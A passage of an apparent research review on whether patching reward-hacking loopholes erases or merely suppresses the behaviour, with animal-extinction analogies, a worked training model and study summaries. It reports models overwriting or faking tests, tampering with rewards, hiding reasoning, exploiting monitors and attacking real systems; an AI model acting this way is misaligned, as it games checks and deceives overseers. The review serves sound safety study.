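Some experiments suggest that extinction can erase at least part of a memory. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, rats that began extinction within 10 minutes to an hour of fear training later showed little or no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery, while rats that began it after 24 to 72 hours showed moderate to strong levels of all three. If this carried over to models, it would be a reason to patch a loophole soon after the model discovers it. However, the finding has not replicated well. In 2008, Schiller and colleagues reported that fear recovered after immediate extinction in both rats and humans, and Woods and Bouton found that immediate extinction was less durable than delayed extinction.

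The evidence from young animals is stronger. *Early experiences and the development of emotional learning systems in rats* reports that extinguished fear readily returns in adult rats, while infants seem to rely on different mechanisms. According to *Perineuronal Nets in the CNS*, extinction erases fear memories in rats younger than about three weeks. Infant rats also forget fear faster than adults do, so when their fear does not return, it is harder to tell whether extinction erased the memory. Other researchers have since observed spontaneous recovery in infants, so extinction probably does not always erase the memory even at that age.

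The change with age may depend on perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around certain neurons as the brain matures. *A Sweet Talk*, a review of research on these nets, notes that they appear in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, at about the time fear memories become resistant to erasure. When researchers dissolved the nets with an enzyme before fear training, adult mice responded to extinction much as juveniles do. Giving the enzyme after fear training but before extinction had no such effect, so the nets seem to matter when the animal first stores the memory. Poli, Viglione and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Disruption of Perineuronal Nets in Mice Lacking Crtl1*, found that disrupting the nets genetically also made fear memories susceptible to erasure.

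Further evidence for removal comes from honeybees, which extend the proboscis when they smell an odor they have learned to associate with sugar water. Sandoz (2004) found that more extinction trials led to less spontaneous recovery, and that after a single conditioning trial the response recovered only once. He concluded that extinction impairs the original association in bees. However, an inhibitory memory that strengthens with more extinction trials could also explain these results.

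In eyeblink conditioning, one test can suggest that extinction erased the learning while another shows that some of it remains. In some experiments, extinguished eyeblinks did not return when the animal received the unconditioned stimulus again by itself. But the rabbits in the previous section relearned an extinguished blink faster than untrained rabbits learned it. *Cerebellar associative sensory learning defects in five mouse autism models* describes a similar effect in mice, whose responses nearly disappeared over four days of extinction and came back within three days of retraining. Researchers attribute this faster relearning partly to changes in the deep cerebellar nuclei, so extinction may reverse learning in one part of the circuit while leaving it intact in another.

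The animal evidence makes partial erasure plausible, but it is weakest for healthy adult mammals, the animals used in most research on relapse. A language model has no known equivalent of perineuronal nets, so its learning might be easier to erase. But it can also tell contexts apart very well, and under the Rescorla-Wagner rule that is enough to protect old learning.

### How much a patch can undo

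An invented example shows what this could mean for a patched model. Let p be the probability that the model hacks when it can. The log-odds of hacking are ln(p / (1 − p)), and suppose that

log-odds = −4 + w + v.

All contexts share the term w, and each context has its own v. These terms all start at zero, so the untrained model hacks 1.8% of the time in every context. Whenever training changes the log-odds in a context, half of the change goes to w and half to that context's v.

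Training with the loophole open in context A raises the log-odds of hacking there from −4 to 2, a hacking rate of 88%. Both w and the v for A are now 3. The developers then patch the environment, and because the model can recognize the patch, the patched environment is a new context, B. The log-odds in B start at −1, because w carries over from A but the v for B is still 0. Training in B lowers them to −5, so the model attempts the hack 0.7% of the time. Half of this drop comes from w, which falls from 3 to 1.

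The developers see a lower rate of hacking than the model had before it learned to hack. But if they return the model to A with the loophole open, its log-odds of hacking are −4 + 1 + 3 = 0, and it hacks half the time. In a context it has never seen, the log-odds are −3 and the rate is 4.7%, more than twice the untrained model's rate. By the measure from the first section, training has removed 44% of the learned excess in A and 88% in the new context.

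If the patched environment instead looks identical to A, training has to lower the log-odds from 2 to −5 in the same context, so w and v each fall by 3.5, to −0.5. The model then hacks 0.7% of the time when the loophole reopens in A and 1.1% of the time in a new context, both less often than the untrained model. On the removal view, a well-disguised patch should have this effect.

The equal split between w and v is only an assumption. With the recognizable patch, the outcome depends heavily on it:

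| Share of each change that goes to w | Hacking back in A | Hacking in a new context |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

If nearly all learning is shared across contexts, patched training nearly removes the hack, even when the model detects the patch. If nearly all learning is local, the hack barely spreads to new contexts, but patched training barely reduces it in the original one. In a real network, the shared portion isn't a single number, and it could differ between learning a hack and unlearning it.

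### Why learning stalls once attempts are rare

Longer training in B could remove the rest of w in principle, but in practice reinforcement learning slows down long before the hacking rate gets low enough. In the example with an equal split, w could return to 0 if the log-odds in B fell from −1 to −7, a hacking rate of 0.09%. The model would still hack 27% of the time in A, because training in B can't change the v of A.

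The reason lies in the policy gradient, the kind of update that GRPO uses. Suppose the model makes a single choice between attempting the hack and working honestly, and let θ be the log-odds of attempting it. An answer with advantage A changes θ by an amount proportional to

- A(1 − p) if it attempts the hack
- −Ap if it does not

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the terms containing p cancel when the changes from all the answers are added together. This leaves the sum of the advantages of the answers that attempted the hack. If no answer in the group attempted it, θ does not change, however much the honest answers differ in reward.

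A failed attempt with an advantage of −0.4 thus lowers θ by the same amount whether hacking is common or rare, but as hacking becomes rarer, there are fewer attempts to penalize. At a hacking rate of 88%, a group of sixteen answers contains about fourteen attempts. At 0.7%, only about one group in ten contains any, and at 0.09%, about one in 70.

Groups in which every answer earns the same reward give no signal either, and some training code skips them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) skip these "degenerate groups" in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

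Averaged over many groups, the change in θ is proportional to −gp(1 − p), where g is the difference in average reward between honest answers and failed hacks. This holds for versions of GRPO that subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, such as the one in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. If g stays constant, lowering the log-odds from −5 to −7 takes about six times as much training as lowering them from −1 to −5. Few developers would train that much longer to remove a behavior that had almost vanished from their logs.

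For the same reason, a model relearns the hack slowly when it starts from a low hacking rate, which complicates the relearning test. Suppose training rewards the hack again, with the same constant gap in reward. In the example, the patched model would take about 2.5 times as long as an untrained model to reach a hacking rate of 50% in B, but less than half as long in a new context. It would seem to have lost the hack if tested in B, but to have kept it if tested in the new context.

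A language model doesn't make a single isolated choice, so training only on honest answers can still change its tendency to hack. But the reward no longer directs that change, and a developer who watches only the patched environment would hardly notice it.

Wu and Tang recorded a case in which hacking declined without a patch and then returned. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in a coding environment with a loophole. From the first step, the models tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of their answers, but these attempts failed, and the models shifted to honest solutions. Later they began to replace the tests with print statements that always passed, and hacking dominated the rest of training. This shows that a hack can become rare after failed attempts and models can still find a version that works later. Because the loophole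 was open throughout, the return doesn't show that a patch would have failed.

### What models learn when they learn to hack

How much there is to remove depends on whether the model learned a handful of tricks for particular situations, a general preference for cheating, or something that affects its behavior well beyond the training tasks. To study this, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes. The models received no documents or hints about the loopholes and had to find them through trial and error.

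Both models learned to hack reliably and in diverse ways. They overwrote tests, read the expected outputs from disk and returned them, and created fake Python modules. One environment contained many tests that the model couldn't overwrite, to force it to find a different hack for each problem. GPT-OSS instead replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking.

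The habit partly carried over to new environments. In one test, the models could gain extra processors to speed up a calculation, and hacking became steadily more common as training went on. They also cheated more often at chess against the Stockfish program. In other tests, they missed loopholes that Yudelson and Ivanov considered obvious, and they tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the reward function. It rarely looked, but it exploited the function the few times it found it.

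Yudelson and Ivanov also looked for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow misbehavior makes a model misbehave much more broadly. They found essentially none in personality questions or in six tests of behavior such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Both models were susceptible to it, since they became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of insecure code. Their best guess is that reinforcement learning gave the models a set of specific strategies and a mild inclination to use them. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more general drive.

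This supports the removal view in one respect. If hacking doesn't become part of a model's general character, a patch has less to undo, and developers may be able to train away the strategies they know about. But if the model learns a set of local strategies instead, much of that learning is in something like v. Training in one patched environment may leave the strategies for other environments intact, and the patched model may rarely have a reason to try them.

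Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also added a prompt telling the model never to reward hack, in some versions calling such behavior "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The hacking rate and the reward dropped but soon rose again. After about 50 steps, the model hacked slightly more than before on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. The model never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning.

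Hacks still earned reward, so this experiment changed the instructions without patching the environment. The initial drop shows that an instruction can reduce hacking without changing the weights, and the recovery shows how quickly reward can override that instruction. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar result with a more thorough intervention. The smaller model GPT-OSS 20b went through three stages of training meant to give it a good character, and was then trained on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. Both results support the removal view's general premise that later rewards can change behavior established by earlier training or instructions. However, the reward favored hacking in both cases, and neither result shows whether the earlier disposition was erased.

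### When training on honest answers increases hacking

The removal view assumes that rewarding honest work at least pushes a model in the right direction. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 study posted on the forum LessWrong, shows that this isn't guaranteed. The experiment used coding problems in which one visible test case was wrong. To pass every test, an answer had to treat the faulty test as a special case, which counted as a hack.

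GPT-4o-mini first answered the problems with a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, and it hacked 28% of the time. The experimenters kept only the honest answers, checked them by hand, and ended up with 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt. Although every example ended in an honest solution, the model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt during fine-tuning, hacking went down.

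The reasoning that came before the answers probably explains this. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one of the tests was wrong. One example discussed adding a workaround for the incorrect test but ended with a proper solution. The fine-tuned model may have learned to reason about the tests this way even without being asked, and this reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

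The experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same examples to check whether the effect was specific to GPT-4o-mini learning from its own answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high hacking rates. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it.

The result is a problem for any claim that honest outcomes are enough, but less so for patching. Developers who patch an environment don't normally generate answers under a prompt that encourages cheating and then delete the prompt. The experimenters think their mechanism is almost certainly not the cause of hacking in today's leading models. A model that needs a patch has usually also learned to hack often, like the two GPT-4.1 models, whose hacking rates fell. One commenter suggested that honest outcomes matter more in such models because their reasoning already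 covers hacking, and training can do little to increase that.

The effect could still arise after a patch. If a model considers overwriting the tests, finds them locked and then solves the problem honestly, the reward strengthens the whole answer, including its search for a way to cheat. The model would succeed honestly in the patched environment but could remain just as ready to look for an exploit elsewhere. Another commenter asked whether the extra hacking would survive ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only honest answers. The study did not include this experiment, which would be close to a direct test of the removal view.

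### Experiments that patch and train on

A direct test of removal would compare a model that learned to hack, and then kept training after a patch, with a control that was never trained to hack. Such experiments are hard to find, although several studies include some of the steps.

Most studies compare separately trained models. The controls in *Shallow Beliefs*, for example, had no history of hacking, so they don't show whether a patch can undo hacking in a model that has learned it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty rewards and then trained new policies on them from scratch, so it tested the repair, but not on a policy that had already learned the exploit. Its results also suggest a limit on how long developers can safely train after a patch. Longer training improved performance in a pandemic policy simulation, but in a blood glucose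 control simulation, it made performance worse when it ran much longer than training had during the repair.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes the closest match to repeated patching. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in simulated regulatory systems. The model proposed a strategy, and a simulator scored the outcome. After each round, the software turned every successful exploit into a written rule and added it to the model's prompt. Strategies that broke one of these rules earned nothing. Training then continued with the same model, as it would after a patch.

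Exploitation persisted, and training made the model better at finding loopholes. On 32 historical regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that legislators or regulators later closed. A version with fixed weights that saw its own growing list of rules found 43%. Patched training may have increased w from the invented example, because each patch removed one exploit while the reward still favored exploitation in general.

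This is more a warning about incomplete patches than evidence against removal. No honest strategy was guaranteed to earn more reward than the next loophole, and the experiment did not include a final test of whether the first exploits came back once the rules were withdrawn.

Denison and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing removal in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model through a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with flattery. The resulting model sometimes tampered with its own reward, which it had never been trained to do. When they retrained it not to game the early environments, tampering in later ones became less common but did not disappear. The retraining therefore changed something that the environments shared, as the removal view predicts, but not enough to remove the behavior.

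## The case for prevention: rolling back or never learning the behavior

Without a comparison model that was never trained on the hack, a developer can't tell how much of the behavior remains after a patch and further training. Proponents of prevention consider this uncertainty reason enough to keep a model from learning the behavior at all. Developers can close loopholes before training starts and deny reward to the hacks that still occur. If the model has already learned to hack, they can roll it back by discarding it and resuming training from an earlier checkpoint.

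### Anthropic's rollback and environment freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the notes also appeared on tasks without one. The model also kept gaming an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint that predated these habits, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn them again.

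By then, the notes had spread beyond the environments that produced them. Correcting those environments would have ended the reward for the notes there. But training would have done little to remove the notes from tasks where they didn't affect reward, a problem that rolling back avoided.

Anthropic does not describe a second run that kept the later weights and continued training them in the corrected environments. The episode shows what a leading developer chose to do when it had a recent checkpoint, but not that further training would have failed.

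In April, Anthropic went further and froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while staff tested and repaired the environments they were responsible for. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix, and each flagged environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share with an exploitable loophole may have been much smaller.

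Unlike the rollback, the freeze did not change existing models, so a model already trained in a faulty environment kept whatever it had learned there.

### What a rollback restores and what it costs

Restoring a checkpoint gives a much stronger guarantee than further training because it undoes everything the model has learned since then, wherever in the network that learning is stored. In the invented example from the previous section, a rollback resets both the shared term w and the local term v. Developers don't need to know whether the model can recognize the patch or in which contexts it might still hack.

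How well rolling back works depends on the checkpoint. Suppose the developers in the example return to a point where training had raised the log-odds of hacking in context A from −4 to −2. The model then hacks 12% of the time in A and 4.7% of the time in a new context. The rate in A is far below the 50% that remained after a recognizable patch and further training, but the rate in a new context is no better than it was after the patch. Getting back to the original 1.8% would require a checkpoint from before the first rewarded hacks, when the logs contain very little to notice.

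Late detection also makes a rollback more expensive. Anthropic did not discover that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was prone to reward hacking until late in its training. Returning to a clean checkpoint could have meant repeating much of the run. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two *MiMo-V2.6* models, so repeating a tenth of that training would cost about $260,000 and cause a delay. A rollback also discards the legitimate skills that the model gained after the checkpoint.

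The restored model is as likely to find the loophole as it was before, so rolling back without changing the environment would probably repeat the failure.

A developer who rolls back knows more about the hack than one starting fresh, because the discarded training leaves useful records. Wong and colleagues took outputs from three runs that had learned to hack and used them to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They then repeated the three runs from the start, with the training data in the same order, and penalized answers that the probe flagged. None of the repeated runs ended in reward hacking. Three runs are a small sample, though, and they think that matching a probe so closely to a run would be too expensive in most commercial training.

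### How OpenAI's goblins reached the next model

Restoring old weights is not enough if the unwanted behavior is also in the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example, explaining why the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. Wong and colleagues count it among recent cases of reward hacking in frontier models, although the model only picked up a verbal habit that its reward happened to favor.

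The first clear sign came in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and the company traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

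The Nerdy system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

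OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The habit had spread to contexts where it was never rewarded. The spread was less even in actual use. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality but by only 64% under the default one, and they fell under the Efficient and Professional personalities.

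The habit could also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. If some of those outputs mention goblins, the model learns the habit directly in the next round of training and then produces more such outputs. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics as well.

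OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward that favored mentions of creatures, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. In Codex, OpenAI addressed the behavior with an instruction in the prompt, and it published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin mentions.

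The sequence of events doesn't suggest that an extinguished behavior returned after a patch. Retiring the Nerdy personality removed the context where the habit was strongest, but it didn't change GPT-5.4's weights. If OpenAI had brought the Nerdy prompt back, the same model would presumably have started talking about goblins again. GPT-5.5 was a later model whose training began before the repair, and its fine-tuning examples contained the habit. It could have learned the habit from those examples, so we don't need a memory that survived the removal of a reward to explain its behavior.

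A developer who restores a clean checkpoint and then fine-tunes it on outputs saved from the discarded run can teach the model the same behavior again. A full rollback therefore has to discard those outputs as well as the weights, which is another reason to prevent the model from learning the behavior in the first place.

### Searching for exploits before training

Xiaomi's developers tried to find the loopholes before their model did. In early experiments, MiMo had often looked up existing fixes instead of writing its own. Asked to repair a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python code, it installed a newer release and read its source code. For *MiMo-V2.6*, the developers deleted build logs, leftover patches and caches that could reveal solutions. They also removed later versions from the Git history and blocked network access to upstream fixes.

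Their hack agent then searched the cleaned environments, starting from the exploits seen in those experiments, and found many others that had never come up in training. Later rounds found more, until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. This is a demanding standard, but meeting it shows only that one agent found nothing, and Zarov and colleagues did find leaks in the released tasks.

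The developers also expected the model to discover new shortcuts as it improved, so they kept auditing its work during training. On coding tasks, a grader set the reward to zero for any answer it confirmed had relied on a leaked solution, before the advantages were calculated. Suppose that four of sixteen answers copy a leaked fix, four solve the task honestly and eight fail. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, and the copied and honest solutions both have an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. Setting the copied answers' rewards to zero lowers the average to 0.25, so the honest solutions have an advantage of +0.75 and the copied ones have −0.25, the same as the failures.

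Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of the model's attempts throughout training. With roughly 25,000 attempts per training step, a 1% rate would mean 250 hacks per step, though none of these earned a reward. The count excludes hacks that the grader missed, which could still have earned full reward.

### Penalizing and screening out hacks

The experiments by Wong and colleagues offer a more controlled test because they include models trained on the same tasks without the loophole. In the other runs, the loophole stayed open and a monitor checked answers for hacks. Flagged answers were either penalized or screened out. Screening removed these answers from training, so they could neither encourage nor discourage hacking.

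A sufficiently accurate penalty makes hacking a poor bet. In the coding environment, the standard penalty reduced the reward for a successful hack from 3.5 points to 0.5. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points

on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 points, given that the model solved about 35% of the problems when hacking usually took off. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, a hack is worth 1.4 points by the same arithmetic, and the extra false alarms make honest attempts worth less than that.

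Actual monitors did worse than such calculations suggest because their mistakes were not random. Screening was also unreliable. Some runs still ended in reward hacking when a probe did the screening, and screening with a language model brought no benefit.

Better design helped in the other two environments. Wong and colleagues made their monitors more sensitive and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable language model as the judge and used the probe for screening instead of penalties. In the medical chat environment, both improved monitors reduced sycophantic answers to the level of the models trained without the loophole. In a task of writing short biographies, where the model could raise its score by inventing facts, the improved judge suppressed the hack completely, but the improved probe reduced it only slightly.

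In these cases, prevention worked even though the loophole was open. But the results varied with the task and the monitor, and Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The evidence that prevention can outlast later repairs is stronger when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models showed no general loss of ability on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed material, they performed at chance level when they had to judge each possible answer separately.

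O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. The same fine-tuning did not bring out dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, because they had never learned it.

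The parallel with reward hacking is limited, and O'Brien and colleagues give the main reason. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small part of its training data, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data with harmful content filtered out, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

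Reward hacking is closer to a propensity. A model is unlikely to learn the details of virus research by trial and error in a coding environment, but Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite a test there without being shown how. Even the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Similarly, a model that has never hacked may do so when an exploit is easy to see.

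### Undetected flaws

Prevention fails when developers don't notice that an environment is flawed. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training. Its monitoring had missed other flaws altogether.

A mistake can also affect several models before anyone finds it. In the same period, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally calculated some rewards using its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. This can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of the chains of thought for Mythos, and that it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a developer finds such an error, the affected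 models may already be in use, and undoing what they learned by rolling back would require replacing them.

Sometimes there is no obvious checkpoint to return to. Anthropic later assessed four security incidents to find out why its models had attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the source of this biased reasoning, but found no single cause. The behavior appeared in reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so rolling back part of that training might have achieved little. Anthropic's pre-release audits had also failed to reveal how serious the problem was.

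Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance, and the consequences of missing it may be severe. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained on 80 hackable environments carried out cyberattacks in simulations, while the checkpoint they started from never did. Incomplete detection is therefore a serious weakness of prevention, but it affects patches just as much, since a developer can't patch a loophole that nobody has found.

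### Models that have never been tempted

Another objection is that a model with no experience of loopholes has not learned to leave them alone. In the invented example, further training with a well-disguised patch in place reduced the hacking rate to below the untrained model's 1.8%, whereas prevention alone would have left it at 1.8%. If the removal view is right about how training generalizes, a model that has tried to hack and failed could end up safer than one that never tried.

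Research on toxic language gives this idea some indirect support. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before any treatment, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to the models' other abilities. One removal method adjusted the models' internal activity as they generated text, which is quite different from training a model after a patch. The experiment shows that exposure to bad material can help with a later repair, but it doesn't show that a model has to practice a hack to learn to avoid it.

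A model can be exposed to an exploit without being rewarded for using it. Under Wong and colleagues' penalties, for example, models could learn to leave a working exploit alone. *MiMo-V2.6* used corrected examples instead. When MiMo had started to hack, the developers had it reflect on the mistake, revise its reasoning and continue the task properly. The paper reports that training on these examples before reinforcement learning improved the model's alignment. The low hacking rate in the later training can't confirm this by itself, because the developers had also removed most of the opportunities to hack by then.

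## Does the behavior return when the context changes?

If a patch only suppresses a behavior, a model that looks repaired should misbehave again when its context resembles the one in which it learned the behavior. This would be the counterpart of renewal in rats, and researchers can test for it by changing the prompt. However, most of their experiments use models that learned to misbehave from written examples rather than from an environment with a loophole, so the results only partly apply to patches.

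### Emergent misalignment

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples contained none of this behavior.

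*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Small models trained on three new datasets gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work, and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 69%.

The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model grades the answers, and the misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that score very low on alignment.

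Early evidence suggested that this rate depends on context. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehavior that appears only when the prompt contains such cues. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, which roughly correspond to the shared and local terms in the invented example of a patched model. If so, a repair could correct the general tendencies and leave the context-specific ones largely in place.

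### Mixing good examples with bad ones

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good examples cancel out bad ones by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe included something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in a dish of baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each training set. The researchers then asked the models the eight standard questions in two versions, one of which mentioned fish or the sea.

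When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, was the same as the original model's. GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave some misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with the sea, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

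The safe and poisonous recipes had the same form, so the obvious difference was whether they contained fish. In another experiment, the good examples looked nothing like the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chats in which GPT-4.1 had written the replies. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to format its answer as a Python string.

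| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Reducing the insecure code from 90% of the mixture to 20% barely lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the cue. Even a model trained on 5% insecure code showed misalignment when it had to answer in a Python string. On some questions, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code.

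The cue doesn't have to be exact either. Misalignment also increased when the question came inside a template for a web application, and increased somewhat when a note described the user as a professional Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, showed the same pattern, and did so again after training on bad security advice, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

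These mixtures are a good model of how a loophole causes unwanted behavior, since a flawed environment is usually one among many sound ones. They are a poorer model of a patch, because after a patch the bad training stops and only the good training continues.

### Benign training after the bad training

Dubiński and colleagues also ran the two kinds of training in sequence, which is much closer to patching an environment and then continuing to train. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of the benign chat, and tested it with and without the coding cue.

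A reasonable estimate of the rate of misaligned answers with the cue before the benign training is 25.0%, the rate in the model whose training mixture was 90% insecure code. After training on 10,000 benign examples, the rate was 0.41% with the cue and about a tenth of that without it. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning scored 0%. With three training runs, eight questions and 100 answers to each, 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one without the cue. The difference is probably not due to chance, but there are too few misaligned answers to put much weight on the exact ratio.

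The misbehavior still appears when the cue is present, which supports the suppression view. A developer who asked only the standard questions would have concluded that it was gone. The pattern seen in GPT-4o also appeared in GPT-4.1 and in a run that used benign chat from a different dataset. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some cued misalignment remained after about 43,000 benign examples.

The size of the change better supports the removal view. If the rate of misaligned answers with the cue began at 25%, benign training on ordinary conversations without the cue eliminated over 98% of the learned excess in the context where the model was most likely to misbehave. In rats that had learned to press for drugs, by contrast, renewal was nearly complete. On balance the experiment favors removal, but a small remainder can still matter at scale. Over a million conversations with the cue, a rate of 0.41% would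 mean about 4,100 misaligned answers.

It's hard to say whether a patch would do better or worse. A developer who repairs a coding environment keeps training the model on code, so the new training is closer to the old context than chat training is to insecure code. But fine-tuning gives the model a good answer to imitate at every step, while reinforcement learning can discourage a hack only when the model attempts it.

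According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. After their models had learned to reward hack and become more broadly misaligned, the researchers gave them safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

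One likely reason for the difference is that one test was closer to the corrective training than the other. A question about making money is still a chat question even if the answer must be a Python string, but an agent using tools to work through a task is in a very different situation. If that is the explanation, 0.41% is too optimistic an estimate for a model whose corrective training and later work have little in common. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues did not repair the hackable environments and continue training in them, so the 70% measures how poorly chat training carries over to agents, not how much of the hacking would remain after a patch.

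### Inoculation prompting

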